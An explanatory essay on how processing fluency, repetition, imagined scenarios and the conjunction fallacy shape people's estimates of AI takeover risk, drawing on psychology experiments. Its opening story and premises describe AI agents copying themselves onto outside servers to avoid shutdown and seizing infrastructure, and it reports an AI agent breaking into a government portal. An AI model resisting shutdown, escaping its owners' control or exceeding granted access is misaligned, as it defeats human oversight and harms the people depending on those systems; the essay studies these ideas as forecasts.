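# How fluency and familiar stories affect forecasts of AI risk

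## Why the feel of a story could distort a probability

Forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence are mostly judgments. A researcher or a member of the public considers some arguments and names a percentage. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people's judgments depend on more than the arguments. People tend to think a claim is more likely if it is easy to read, if they have encountered it before or if they can picture it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from trivia questions, advertising and everyday risks, and it is unclear how much of it applies to an event that has never happened.

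An AI takeover is a future in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. Here is one argument that this could happen, told as a story:

> Mara works nights at a company that has handed its purchasing to an AI agent. The agent's job is to keep deliveries on time, and a shutdown would make deliveries late. One night in March it copies itself onto rented servers in three countries. Mara sees the bill at breakfast and cancels its passwords, but that no longer stops it. Other companies' agents have done the same. By autumn they run the ports and power stations, and nobody can carry out parliament's vote to switch them off.

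And here it is as premises:

1. Companies will give AI agents lasting goals and wide access to computers and money.
2. A shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal, so a capable agent has a reason to prevent one.
3. Some agents will be able to prevent it, for instance by copying themselves onto machines their owners do not control.
4. If enough agents do this in systems that people depend on, people will lose control and will not get it back.

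Suppose one group reads only the story, another reads only the premises, and both then estimate the probability of an AI takeover this century. Mara, the month and the three countries add no support to the argument. Taken literally, they make the story less probable, since a takeover could happen without any of them, so the question has to be about takeover in general. The two groups might still give different numbers. One reader of the story might give a higher number because the example of a late delivery helped them understand the second premise, which would be a good reason. Another might go higher because the story was easy to read and easy to picture, which would not be a good reason. A third might go lower because the story sounds like a film.

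### Ease, familiarity and vividness

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 100%. *Argument structure* is the premises and how they support the conclusion, apart from wording and story. *Vividness* is how concrete, detailed and easy to picture a description is. The two texts above have the same argument structure, but the story is much more vivid.

*Processing fluency* is the ease a reader feels when reading, understanding, recalling or imagining something, so it describes the reader's experience rather than the text. Dark type on a white page is easy to read (perceptual fluency), and a coherent passage that fits what the reader already knows is easy to understand (conceptual fluency). Examples can also come to mind quickly (fluency of recall), and a scene can be easy to picture (fluency of imagery). *Familiarity* is the feeling of having met a claim or story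 before, whether or not the person remembers where. Repetition tends to produce both familiarity and fluency, but *The Trajectory of Truth*, a study of how repetition works over time, treats them as separate mechanisms. A reader may think "I have seen this somewhere", or may just find the sentence easy to read.

People also use fluency of recall to judge how frequent or probable something is, a habit called the availability heuristic. The more easily examples come to mind, the more common or likely the thing seems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, retells the classic demonstration in a draft chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). Most people guess that more English words start with R than have R as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words are much easier to recall by their first letter.

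People's examples of risks come largely from the news. Stomach cancer kills about five times as many people as homicide, but people in a 1978 study judged homicide the more frequent cause of death. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe two separate ways such judgments can go wrong. Newspapers report more homicides than stomach cancer deaths, so the sample is skewed. Homicide reports are also more vivid, so even a fair sample could leave a skewed impression. Both problems could also affect how people judge the risks of AI.

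These kinds of ease seem to differ in how much they affect judgments of truth, though the older literature more or less treated them as one thing. That treatment is plausible because, as Schwarz (2023) explains in *What makes narratives feel right?*, people notice their feelings better than they notice where the feelings come from, so they can mistake a legible font for a coherent story. But Wänke and Undorf (2024), in *The Divided Tribes of Fluency*, found that conceptual fluency affects judgments of truth more than perceptual fluency does, and *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the effect of repetition as very robust but results from visual contrast as mixed. So there is little reason to expect a nicer typeface to change anyone's credence in an AI takeover much, while forty years of hearing about one is more likely to.

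### When familiarity is evidence

Trusting a feeling of familiarity is not always a mistake. Whether it is one depends on how the claim became familiar, and Bayes' theorem makes the dependence exact:

$$\frac{p(\text{true}\mid\text{familiar})}{p(\text{false}\mid\text{familiar})}=\frac{p(\text{familiar}\mid\text{true})}{p(\text{familiar}\mid\text{false})}\times\frac{p(\text{true})}{p(\text{false})}$$

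Familiarity with a claim is evidence for it to the extent that people would be more likely to have encountered it if it were true than if it were false.

Reber and Unkelbach analyze only statements that a person has already encountered, and they assume that the true and false ones become equally fluent. The middle fraction is then exactly 1, so the probability that a fluent statement is true equals the share of truths among all the statements the person has encountered. If that share is above half, going by fluency beats guessing. A reviewer of their paper considered a wider pool containing every possible statement, with one in a thousand true, a one-in-three chance that a true statement becomes fluent and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a false one does. On those numbers, fluency is very strong evidence, raising the probability that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 25%, but the statement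 is still probably false.

Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons to think that most of what people encounter is true, and both are sensible for settled facts. There is one correct figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and many wrong ones, so the correct figure should turn up more often than any particular wrong one. Speakers also mostly say what they believe. Neither reason seems to apply to an AI takeover. Nobody knows the answer yet, so people cannot be repeating the correct forecast because it is correct, and a screenwriter is not asserting anything. Studios would presumably have made films about robot uprisings whether the real chance was 0.1% or 50%, so the middle fraction is close to 1 for the part of the familiarity that comes from cinema.

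Readers could in principle allow for this, but they may not do it unprompted. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) had 527 people read statements about invented products, each labelled as advertising, as a scientific study or not at all. Advertising made up 60% of the statements for one group and 20% for the other. Both groups later rated the statements they had already read as truer than new ones, and the share of advertising made no detectable difference. These were trivial claims that people had read minutes before, unlike a view of the future built up over decades. The result is still relevant because people did not lower their trust in familiarity when most of it came from a source with an interest in persuading them.

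Real incidents also make a scenario familiar, but they are evidence too. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the Australian government's revelation in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked its Medicare Statistics Portal and reached both public and non-public files. Anyone who read this found the idea of an AI agent breaking into a system more familiar afterwards, and was right to think it more likely too, because reporters write such stories when such things happen. Still, familiarity doesn't always match the evidence. The break-in took place in June, so the evidence existed over the summer, before the public had any feeling about it. Someone who read a second article on the same day, Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026), would have found the idea more familiar still, though it covered the same break-in. (Kobie's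 subject, the months that OpenAI took to disclose the incident, is evidence that the public may not know of every case.) The incident supports the premises about access and ability in the case for AI takeover, but it has very little bearing on whether people could lose control for good.

### The matched-versions test

*Matched versions* are texts that make the same claims on the same evidence but differ in ease, familiarity or story form. Readers should reach the same credence from either version. If researchers assign versions at random, ask everyone the same question and get different answers, something other than the argument has influenced at least one of the groups. Two articles with the same facts would be a matched pair even if one of them were read three times. An article that reports the Medicare break-in and one that omits it are not a matched pair, because the first contains a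 fact that the second lacks.

Gaps between probabilities are easier to compare in *log-odds*, ln(p/(1−p)), than in percentage points. A move from 5% to 10% is about 0.75 in log-odds, and a move from 50% to 55% is about 0.20. This fits the sense that doubling a small risk is a bigger change of mind than slightly raising an even chance.

A gap between the two groups' estimates does not show which group is closer to the truth. Some people who read the argument as numbered premises will have stopped paying attention early, and their low estimates may reflect that. A fair comparison therefore has to check what people understood. If the story version only helped readers grasp a premise, the gap comes from the argument rather than from the feel of the story.

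Schwarz suggests two ways to separate the effect of a text's content from the effect of how it feels to read. An experimenter can keep the words the same but make them easier or harder to read, for example by changing the print font. Or the experimenter can give readers an irrelevant explanation for how the text feels, and the feeling should then lose some or all of its influence. The second method assumes that readers consult the feeling when they make a judgment. *Illusory implications* contrasts this view with an older one, in which people believe any idea by default as soon as they entertain it and have to make an effort to unbelieve it. If the older view is right, explaining the feeling away will help less.

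### Why AI catastrophe is especially exposed

People can check their feelings about the risk of house fires against records, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002), because only the inhabitants of surviving planets can consult their record. They would find no existential catastrophe in it even if most planets like theirs had suffered one.

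Forecasters of AI catastrophe also lack feedback. A weather forecaster who says 80% too often finds out within weeks. Bostrom writes that one defining feature of existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently cripple its future, is that trial and error doesn't work, and he warns that a demonstration of the danger "might itself be the end". Smaller mishaps do provide feedback, but it may be misleading. Yudkowsky's draft cites research from the 1960s on people living on flood plains, who seemed to prepare only for floods as bad as the worst they had recently experienced. A run of contained AI incidents could likewise lead people to prepare only for contained ones.

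Yudkowsky reports in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Few other risks have so many familiar fictional scenes and so little real experience to compare them with.

### Two early claims of inflation

Bostrom made the first of these claims in 2002 and called it good-story bias. He wrote that if television, films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people should suspect themselves of overrating the futures that make good stories. His example of an overrated scenario is human heroes repelling an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, so the bias need not inflate estimates of the risk from AI. His underrated scenario is sudden extinction with no warning and no successor, which "wouldn't be much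 fun to watch". Correcting for the bias would shift probability towards the existential risks that make poor stories, and he added that it might also raise the total probability of existential risk.

The "possibly" matters because a future in which AI turns out to be a fairly ordinary technology would also make a dull story. Correcting for good-story bias lowers the probability of a robot war, but it doesn't determine how much of that probability should go to quiet extinction and how much to an uneventful future. Bostrom also had no measurements. He called the psychology of risk perception "active but rather messy", described the data on biases in risk estimates as ambiguous, and thought that even firm findings about personal risks would need care when applied to existential ones.

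In the published version of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2008) observed that journalists writing about AI cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were documentaries. The journalists know that the films are fiction, but they still treat them as something that happened once and might happen again. He called this generalization from fictional evidence and described it as a mix of availability and anchoring, the pull of a number or idea that a person has just considered. In the best-known anchoring experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answers were 25 and 45. Yudkowsky asked what effect a whole film might have if a spin of a wheel can do that. The question is fair, but he had no experiment to answer it with. Unlike the wheel, *The Terminator* doesn't give people a number on the same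 scale as the answer.

His essay from the year before makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on films raising anyone's probability estimate. A story cannot contain a probability distribution. He shows this with an unreadable scene whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. An author has to choose one course of events and fill it with detail. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has therefore picked one possibility out of a vast number before looking at any evidence, and narrowing down those possibilities is most of the work of forecasting. People then discuss who would win the war, and nobody asks what other kinds of AI might be built.

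Yudkowsky also warns in his chapter that vivid detail can inflate confidence as well as fear. A detailed reassurance ("this is safe because of A, B, C, D and E") can seem more convincing, even though a failure of any one of the five could be fatal.

### The opposite hypothesis

Resemblance to fiction might also make people *dismiss* a risk. Yudkowsky hints at this when he complains that talk of films creates an atmosphere of entertainment in which the thought of taking the matter seriously gets lost. Reber and Unkelbach describe experiments in which people who believed that most familiar statements were false took familiarity as a sign of falsehood. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true. Someone who thinks of robot uprisings as science fiction may recognise Mara's story within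 two sentences and judge it less likely because it is familiar.

The matched-versions test can detect an effect in either direction, but opposite effects can cancel out in the average. If the story moves half of its readers from 10% to 15% and the other half from 10% to 5%, the mean is still 10%, as it would be if the story had moved nobody. An experimenter would also have to look at the spread of answers, or ask readers beforehand what they think of science fiction.

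## How repetition makes claims and imagined events more believable

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have read it before, even when the first reading gave them no reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect* and have studied it since 1977. In the usual experiment, people read some statements, wait, and then rate how true those statements are when mixed with new ones, which they also rate.

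The experiment in *The Trajectory of Truth* followed this plan with 567 adults in Britain. They first read 64 trivia statements, half true and half false, and sorted each one under a topic such as geography or sport, so they had to read it but did not have to judge whether it was true. The researchers had tested a larger set on other people and kept the statements those people were least certain about. One true statement was that the area between the eyebrows is called the glabella, and a false one was that a galactic year lasts 2,500 Earth years. Immediately after the sorting, participants rated 16 of the old statements and 16 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They did this again after a day, a week and a month, with different statements each time.

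New statements averaged about 4.1 on every occasion. Old ones averaged 4.80 immediately, 4.53 after a day, 4.41 after a week and 4.28 after a month, so the gap shrank from 0.68 points to 0.14. About 85% of the participants gave old statements higher ratings overall, but most of the effect of a single reading wore off within weeks. An article about an AI takeover that someone read a month ago and hasn't thought about since should therefore have very little remaining effect, though a theme that comes back every few weeks may have a more lasting one.

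### What makes the effect larger or smaller

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 measurements from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some small studies with weak or null results were never published. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated an average effect of g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The statistic g is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the ratings. At 0.37, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time.

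The average hides a lot of variation between studies:

| Condition | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Unrelated task at first reading | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Truth judgment at first reading | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| No cue about whether the claim is true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Cue that the claim is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |
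| No warning before first reading | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| Warning before first reading | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |

People often meet claims about AI risk as headlines, so the headline figure of 0.17 may be a better guide than 0.41. Ye and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Researchers often don't choose headlines whose truth is uncertain, and the headline format may put readers on their guard.

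Asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first read it removes most of the effect of repetition. Early judgment is therefore a possible remedy, though the protection seems to fade after about two days. Cinema audiences, by contrast, follow the plot without first being asked how likely a machine uprising is.

People given a warning learn that some of the statements they are about to read are false, but not which ones. A cue concerns a particular statement. Ye and colleagues detected no effect of warnings, whether they came before the first reading or before the final ratings. Cues on average reversed the effect of repetition, so that people rated the repeated statements as less true than new ones. The strongest cue was a correction some time after the first reading (−1.12, from only seven measurements), while a plain "false" label did almost nothing (0.04, from five). Forecasts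 of AI catastrophe can come with warnings but not with cues of this kind, because nobody can correct them. A viewer who knows that *The Terminator* is fiction knows that its events did not happen, but can't conclude from this that nothing similar will.

These studies also leave a gap that matters for the matched-versions test, because in nearly all of them each person rated both repeated and new statements. Only five of the 366 measurements compared people who saw only repeated statements with people who saw only new ones, and those gave an effect of 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61. A familiar statement may feel easy partly because it contrasts with unfamiliar ones. *The illusory certainty* (Stump, Voss and Rummel, 2024) cites an experiment in which the effect appeared only when people saw easy and difficult statements mixed together. The effect could therefore be smaller in a survey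 that asks for a single probability of an AI takeover, since respondents see no unfamiliar statement for comparison.

### Ease or connections in memory

The most common explanation is processing fluency. A repeated statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites supporting experiments in which a legible font or clear speech made statements seem truer without any repetition.

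In 2017 the psychologists Unkelbach and Rom proposed an alternative, the referential theory, which holds that a statement seems true when its parts connect coherently in memory, and that repetition builds or strengthens those connections. Stump and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The California Condor is the world's largest bird of prey." The parts fit together for someone who vaguely remembers that condors are huge. If the sentence is about the California sparrow hawk, they don't fit, even though the reader still knows something about each of them.

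The two explanations overlap, because a well-connected statement is also easier to process. Their predictions differ when people read a contradiction of something they have already seen. *Illusory implications* describes an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which people responded faster to such contradictions than to entirely new statements, which suggests that the contradictions were easier to process. People nevertheless rated them as less true. Ease alone should have raised the ratings, so this result is evidence that meaning plays some role. It doesn't rule out fluency as one cause among several, and Ye and colleagues treat the two accounts as compatible.

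How much films could make serious arguments about AI risk more believable depends on whether repetition works through ease or through consistent connections. If ease matters, years of films about robot wars might make almost any sentence about machines defeating people easier to process. If connections matter, the meaning has to stay consistent from one encounter to the next. A film about a machine that hates humanity would then do little to support the premise that a shutdown gets in the way of an agent's goals, although it might still make the bare claim that AI could take control more believable. In the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed, repeating the gist of a statement in new words worked at least as well as repeating it word for word, so the effect probably doesn't depend on people retaining the exact wording.

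### How many repetitions it takes

Hassan and Barber tested how repeating a statement many times affects belief in it. In their second experiment, 57 people spent about an hour reading trivia statements, some once and others 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later, they rated the truth of these and new statements on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, and statements read once averaged 4.26. Those read 9, 18 and 27 times averaged 4.78, 4.72 and 4.87, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Their first experiment had 51 people and up to nine readings. In both experiments, ratings rose roughly logarithmically, with the first reading adding the most and each further reading adding less.

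Most adults who answer a survey about AI takeover are probably well along this curve, so one more article should barely change their belief. For the same reason, an experiment that gives people one more exposure and finds no change would reveal very little about the effect of all the earlier ones. To measure that effect, researchers would need people who had never come across the idea, and they are hard to find. The comparison with everyday exposure is also loose, because Hassan and Barber presented all the repetitions in a single session. They expected that spreading them out would strengthen the effect.

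### Claims that people already reject

Repetition can easily make trivia more believable because few people have opinions about it. Many people do have opinions about AI takeover, so the closest comparison may be a pair of experiments on climate change by Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. Their main analyses covered 47 and 110 Americans who accepted climate science. Participants saw claims typical of climate scientists or sceptics for eight seconds each. After 15 minutes of other tasks, they rated old and new claims from 1 to 6.

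Participants believed the scientists' claims more than the sceptics', but a single earlier exposure also raised their ratings of the sceptics' claims, from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second. Among the 36 people in the second experiment whom a standard questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about the climate, ratings rose from 2.97 to 3.50, the middle of the scale. Jiang and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effects of repetition on welcome and unwelcome claims. Half of the sceptics' claims in the first experiment were true, so some of the higher ratings may have been more accurate. The participants were also not defending a position against an opponent. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that firm views about AI protect people from the effect of repetition.

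Knowledge doesn't seem to protect people completely either. Hassan and Barber cite experiments by Fazio and colleagues in which repetition made even statements that contradicted what participants knew seem truer, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Ye and colleagues say that repetition has not reliably had this effect on extremely implausible statements. But a 2022 study by Lacassagne and colleagues found that several repetitions raised the truth ratings of statements such as "The earth is a perfect square", although people still judged them false.

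That last finding is a problem for anyone studying small probabilities, because truth scales with six or seven points cannot detect changes in them. A person whose estimate rises from 0.1% to 1% now considers the risk ten times larger, a change of 2.3 in log-odds, but would tick "definitely false" both times. Many estimates of AI catastrophe are in this range.

Repetition also affects how sure people are of their judgments. Stump and colleagues analysed three datasets from 247 people, who marked each statement true or false and then rated their certainty from 1 to 6. Ten minutes after the first reading, certainty was 0.6 to 0.75 points higher for repeated statements than for new ones. After a week, the difference was 0.15 to 0.3 points. In the ten-minute test, people were more certain about repeated statements even when they marked them false, by about 0.2 to 0.4 points, though the increase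 was larger when they marked them true.

Someone who is confident that a claim is false gives it a low probability. So a person who dismisses the idea of an AI takeover might become more dismissive after hearing it many times, while the same exposure makes other people more inclined to believe it. Part of the result could have a simpler explanation, though. Repetition leads people to judge some doubtful statements true, so the statements they still judge false are the ones they were surest about to begin with.

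### Beliefs that follow from repeated claims

*Illusory implications* reports three preregistered experiments on whether repeating a claim can also affect belief in a claim that it implies but that people have never seen. Participants read, for example, that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903. This false statement implies that the race continued through both world wars. Other false statements contradicted true ones. One said that no American astronaut had died since the Challenger disaster of 1986, although the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003.

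After people read a premise, their ratings rose for statements that followed from it and fell for statements that conflicted with it. Familiarity alone would not explain the fall, because it should raise ratings of related statements or leave them unchanged. People seem to have partly believed the premise and reasoned from it. They did this in the third experiment (475 people) even though they were reminded, each time they compared two statements, that these could be true or false.

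The effects were small. In the third experiment, the main analysis gave an interval that narrowly excluded zero, while a simpler analysis that sorted the answers into true and false gave one that included it. The first experiment found an effect on implied statements but, somewhat oddly, its main comparison did not find one on the premises themselves.

If the effect is real, it is harder to separate an argument from its familiarity. Someone who has often heard that AI agents will resist being switched off may give that premise more weight than the evidence warrants, and then reason correctly from it to a higher credence in a takeover. The matched-versions test would not detect this, because readers of the numbered premises and readers of Mara's story would both start out too confident in the premise, and their answers could match exactly.

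### Imagining events that have not happened

The findings above concern statements that are already true or false. Separate research tests whether imagining a future event makes it seem more likely. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) traces this research to an experiment by Carroll before the 1976 US presidential election. People who imagined how Jimmy Carter might win were more likely to predict that he would, and the same was true for Gerald Ford. This is the closest of the older experiments to a forecast of a public event. But people who imagine how a candidate could win may also think of real reasons why he would, so better arguments could explain some of the change. The experiment also concerned a kind of event that Americans had seen many times.

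Szpunar and Schacter studied personal events instead. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random. The students had 12.5 seconds for each of 90 combinations to imagine an encounter within the next five years that would feel positive, negative or neutral. The next day they imagined half of the events three more times, then went through all 90 again and rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5.

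Repetition raised the average for positive events from 2.47 to 2.81 and for negative events from 2.27 to 2.77. Neutral events went from 2.66 to 2.79, which was not a statistically reliable change. So the unpleasant events started out as the least plausible and gained the most, until the three kinds were level. The initial discount was probably sensible. When the researchers asked half of the students what their next five years would contain, they expected only 18% of their daily experiences to be negative and 44% to be neutral. A later brain-imaging study, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, found a similar overall difference, 2.93 for events that people had imagined often against 2.60 for the others. (Alternatives to past events are a separate question, which De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the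 Past*, took up.)

An AI takeover is a negative event, and people who worry about it presumably imagine it more than once. The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in arousal and, to a lesser extent, in ease and detail. The study had only thirty participants and these are correlations, so they are at best weak evidence about the cause. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility because they feared that likelihood ratings would all be at the bottom of the scale. But someone can come to find a takeover quite plausible, in the sense of being able to see how it would happen, without changing the probability they assign to it.

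*Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023) measured something closer to a forecast, namely how strongly people believed that an imagined event would happen. In the first experiment, 32 young adults picked everyday events, such as a bike ride or a museum visit, that either fitted or clashed with their plans for the next month, and imagined each one three times. Belief did not rise for either kind of event. The data were about 11 times as likely if repetition had no effect than if it had one for events that fitted people's plans, and about 7 times as likely for events that clashed with them.

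In the second experiment, 69 people imagined events they were sure would happen and events they were unsure about. Belief rose only for the uncertain events. By the third round, the odds of a higher rating on the seven-point scale were 1.75 times what they had been in the first. These odds describe where people marked the scale, so they don't mean that people thought the events were 1.75 times as likely. The effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how easy or how detailed the imagined event was, which fits the idea that repetition raises belief by making events easier to imagine and more detailed.

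Garcia Jimenez and colleagues conclude that what people know about their own lives overrides repetition when it gives a clear answer. That is reasonable, but in the first experiment repetition made the events faster to construct and more detailed, not easier to imagine. If repetition affects belief by making events easier to imagine, that experiment was a weak test of the conclusion.

Applied to AI, their conclusion would mean that repeated imagining affects people who have no settled view but not convinced believers or sceptics. In the climate experiments, however, firm opinions offered little protection. The results may differ because people think harder about their own plans than about matters that seem remote, and so rely less on ease. An AI takeover would affect everyone, but most people probably check the idea against what they know more as they would a trivia question than as they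 would a plan for a bike ride next month.

### The effect in percentage points

Suppose people's credences in an AI takeover have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. An effect as large as the average in Ye and colleagues' analysis would then be

$$0.37 \times 25 = 9.25,$$

or about 9 points. The figure for headlines, 0.17, would give about 4 points. If credences had a standard deviation of only 10 points, the average effect would also come to about 4.

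This gives a sense of scale, but it is not a prediction. For one thing, there is no reason to think that repetition adds the same number of points for someone who starts at 45% as for someone who starts at 5%. A 9-point increase is a change of 0.36 in log-odds for the first person and 1.13 for the second.

The effect size in this calculation also comes from a different kind of judgment. In most of the studies, people marked a short scale or chose between true and false, usually for trivia they had read once, not long before. Only six of the 366 measurements used a 100-point slider, the format most like a credence. Their average effect was 0.23, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.62. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, that average is an increase of about 6 points, and the interval runs from a fall of 4 to a rise of nearly 16.

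## How added detail changes the judged probability of a scenario

Every event added to a story like Mara's makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. For any two events A and B,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\times P(B\mid A) \le P(A),$$

because P(B∣A), the probability of B if A has happened, can't be more than 1. The loss adds up quickly. A scenario of ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has a probability of

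$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

Most readers would think each step in such a scenario is safe to assume, but the scenario as a whole will probably not happen. People often judge a scenario to be more probable when it includes more detail. This is an example of the *conjunction fallacy*, the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

### A break in relations, with and without an invasion

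The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiments on this error in 1983. They ran one at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means, which suit very small numbers) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The combination was less probable, but its average estimate was more than three times as high, a difference of 1.21 in log-odds.

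The gaps were smaller on other questions. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and that of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Among 245 students in British Columbia, the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

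Each person in these experiments saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the second group's higher estimate may not have been a mistake. Perhaps an invasion was the most likely way for relations to break down, and the first group didn't think of it. Their 0.14% would then be too low, and the second group would be better informed. This explanation is less convincing for professional analysts in the summer of 1982, when Poland had been under martial law for seven months, but people can know about a danger without having it in mind when they answer a question. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI takeover is more likely after reading a scenario may not be making a mistake, since they may have learned of a route they had overlooked.

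Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge such a scenario by how readily the cause would produce the effect. An invasion of Poland would very plausibly have led to a diplomatic break, and that strong link raises people's estimate of the probability that both would happen, even though the invasion itself was unlikely.

Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. 58% chose the second answer, which is wrong. When the person over 55 was a different man, Mr. G., errors fell to 29%. The added fact was just as likely as before, but it no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

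Motives seem to work the same way. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked what the police might find by likelihood. 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" above drug addiction, but 50% did when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raised the judged probability most when it explained the act, was fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to people immediately. In Mara's story, the agent avoids a shutdown because deliveries would be late, a motive that fits this description well.

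### Objections to the conjunction fallacy

Most of the debate has been about the Linda problem, in which people read a sketch of Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most of them rank "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". Critics reply that this ranking may be sensible, because someone who sees both options may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. That can't explain the Istanbul result, because nobody there saw both scenarios.

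Another possibility is that people take "probable" to mean "plausible" or "a good story". Tversky and Kahneman therefore ran a version that used bets on die rolls and never mentioned the word. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and students could bet on one of several sequences turning up in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could not appear unless the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for a real prize of $25, 65% bet on the longer sequence, as did 62% of those who only imagined playing. Misunderstanding "probable" is therefore unlikely to explain why people choose the more detailed option.

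The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, reviewing the exchange in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's approach but less so to the attempt to discard the original findings. The 1983 experiments had already produced strong evidence for the objection. When students estimated what percentage of surveyed men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. That share fell to 25% when students estimated how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

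So people can follow the rule when the question makes it obvious that one group is part of another. This is much less obvious in a narrative, where each event seems to lead to the next and nobody asks for the probability of the parts. There is also no natural set of 100 cases to count when the event is an AI takeover.

Later experiments have mostly changed the estimated size of the error. Sides and colleagues (2002) had people bet on future events, which removes most doubts about wording, and still found the error. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that small payments for correct answers made it noticeably less common in the Linda problem, and that letting people discuss the problem in groups of three reduced it much further. The group result is encouraging for forecasters who work in teams, but less relevant to someone who reads a scenario alone and is then asked for one number.

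### Support theory and unpacking

A scenario adds events that must all happen. A writer can also list several ways the same event could happen, which is called *unpacking*. Unpacking doesn't change the event's true probability. "Death from heart disease, cancer or any other natural cause" means the same as "death from natural causes", but people give the longer description a higher probability.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they called hypotheses, instead of to the events themselves. Each hypothesis has some amount of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems at the time. The judged probability that hypothesis A is true rather than B is

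$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

Suppose someone's support for "AI takeover" is 2 and their support for "no AI takeover" is 8, in arbitrary units. Their credence in a takeover is 2/(2+8), or 20%. Now a researcher describes the takeover side as "agents copying themselves beyond their owners' control, AI systems seizing weapons, a gradual handover that people can't reverse, or any other kind of takeover". Each item brings to mind some evidence that the short description did not, and support for a takeover rises to 3.5. The credence becomes 3.5/(3.5+8), or about 30%.

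Unpacking the other side has the reverse effect. If the researcher had instead listed ways for a takeover not to happen (progress stalls, safety methods work, governments restrict the dangerous systems, or anything else), support for that outcome might have risen from 8 to 12, and the credence in a takeover would have fallen to 2/(2+12), or about 14%. With both lists, it would be about 23%. The log-odds of a takeover are ln(s(A)/s(B)), so a list that multiplies one side's support by a given factor always moves the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the starting credence.

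One experiment was designed to rule out the possibility that people take the list as a hint from the researcher that these causes matter. People took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. A random digit can't be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. According to Tversky and Koehler, judgments of two complementary hypotheses add up to 100%, and the excess appears when people judge three or more hypotheses separately. The excess is larger for probabilities than for frequencies.

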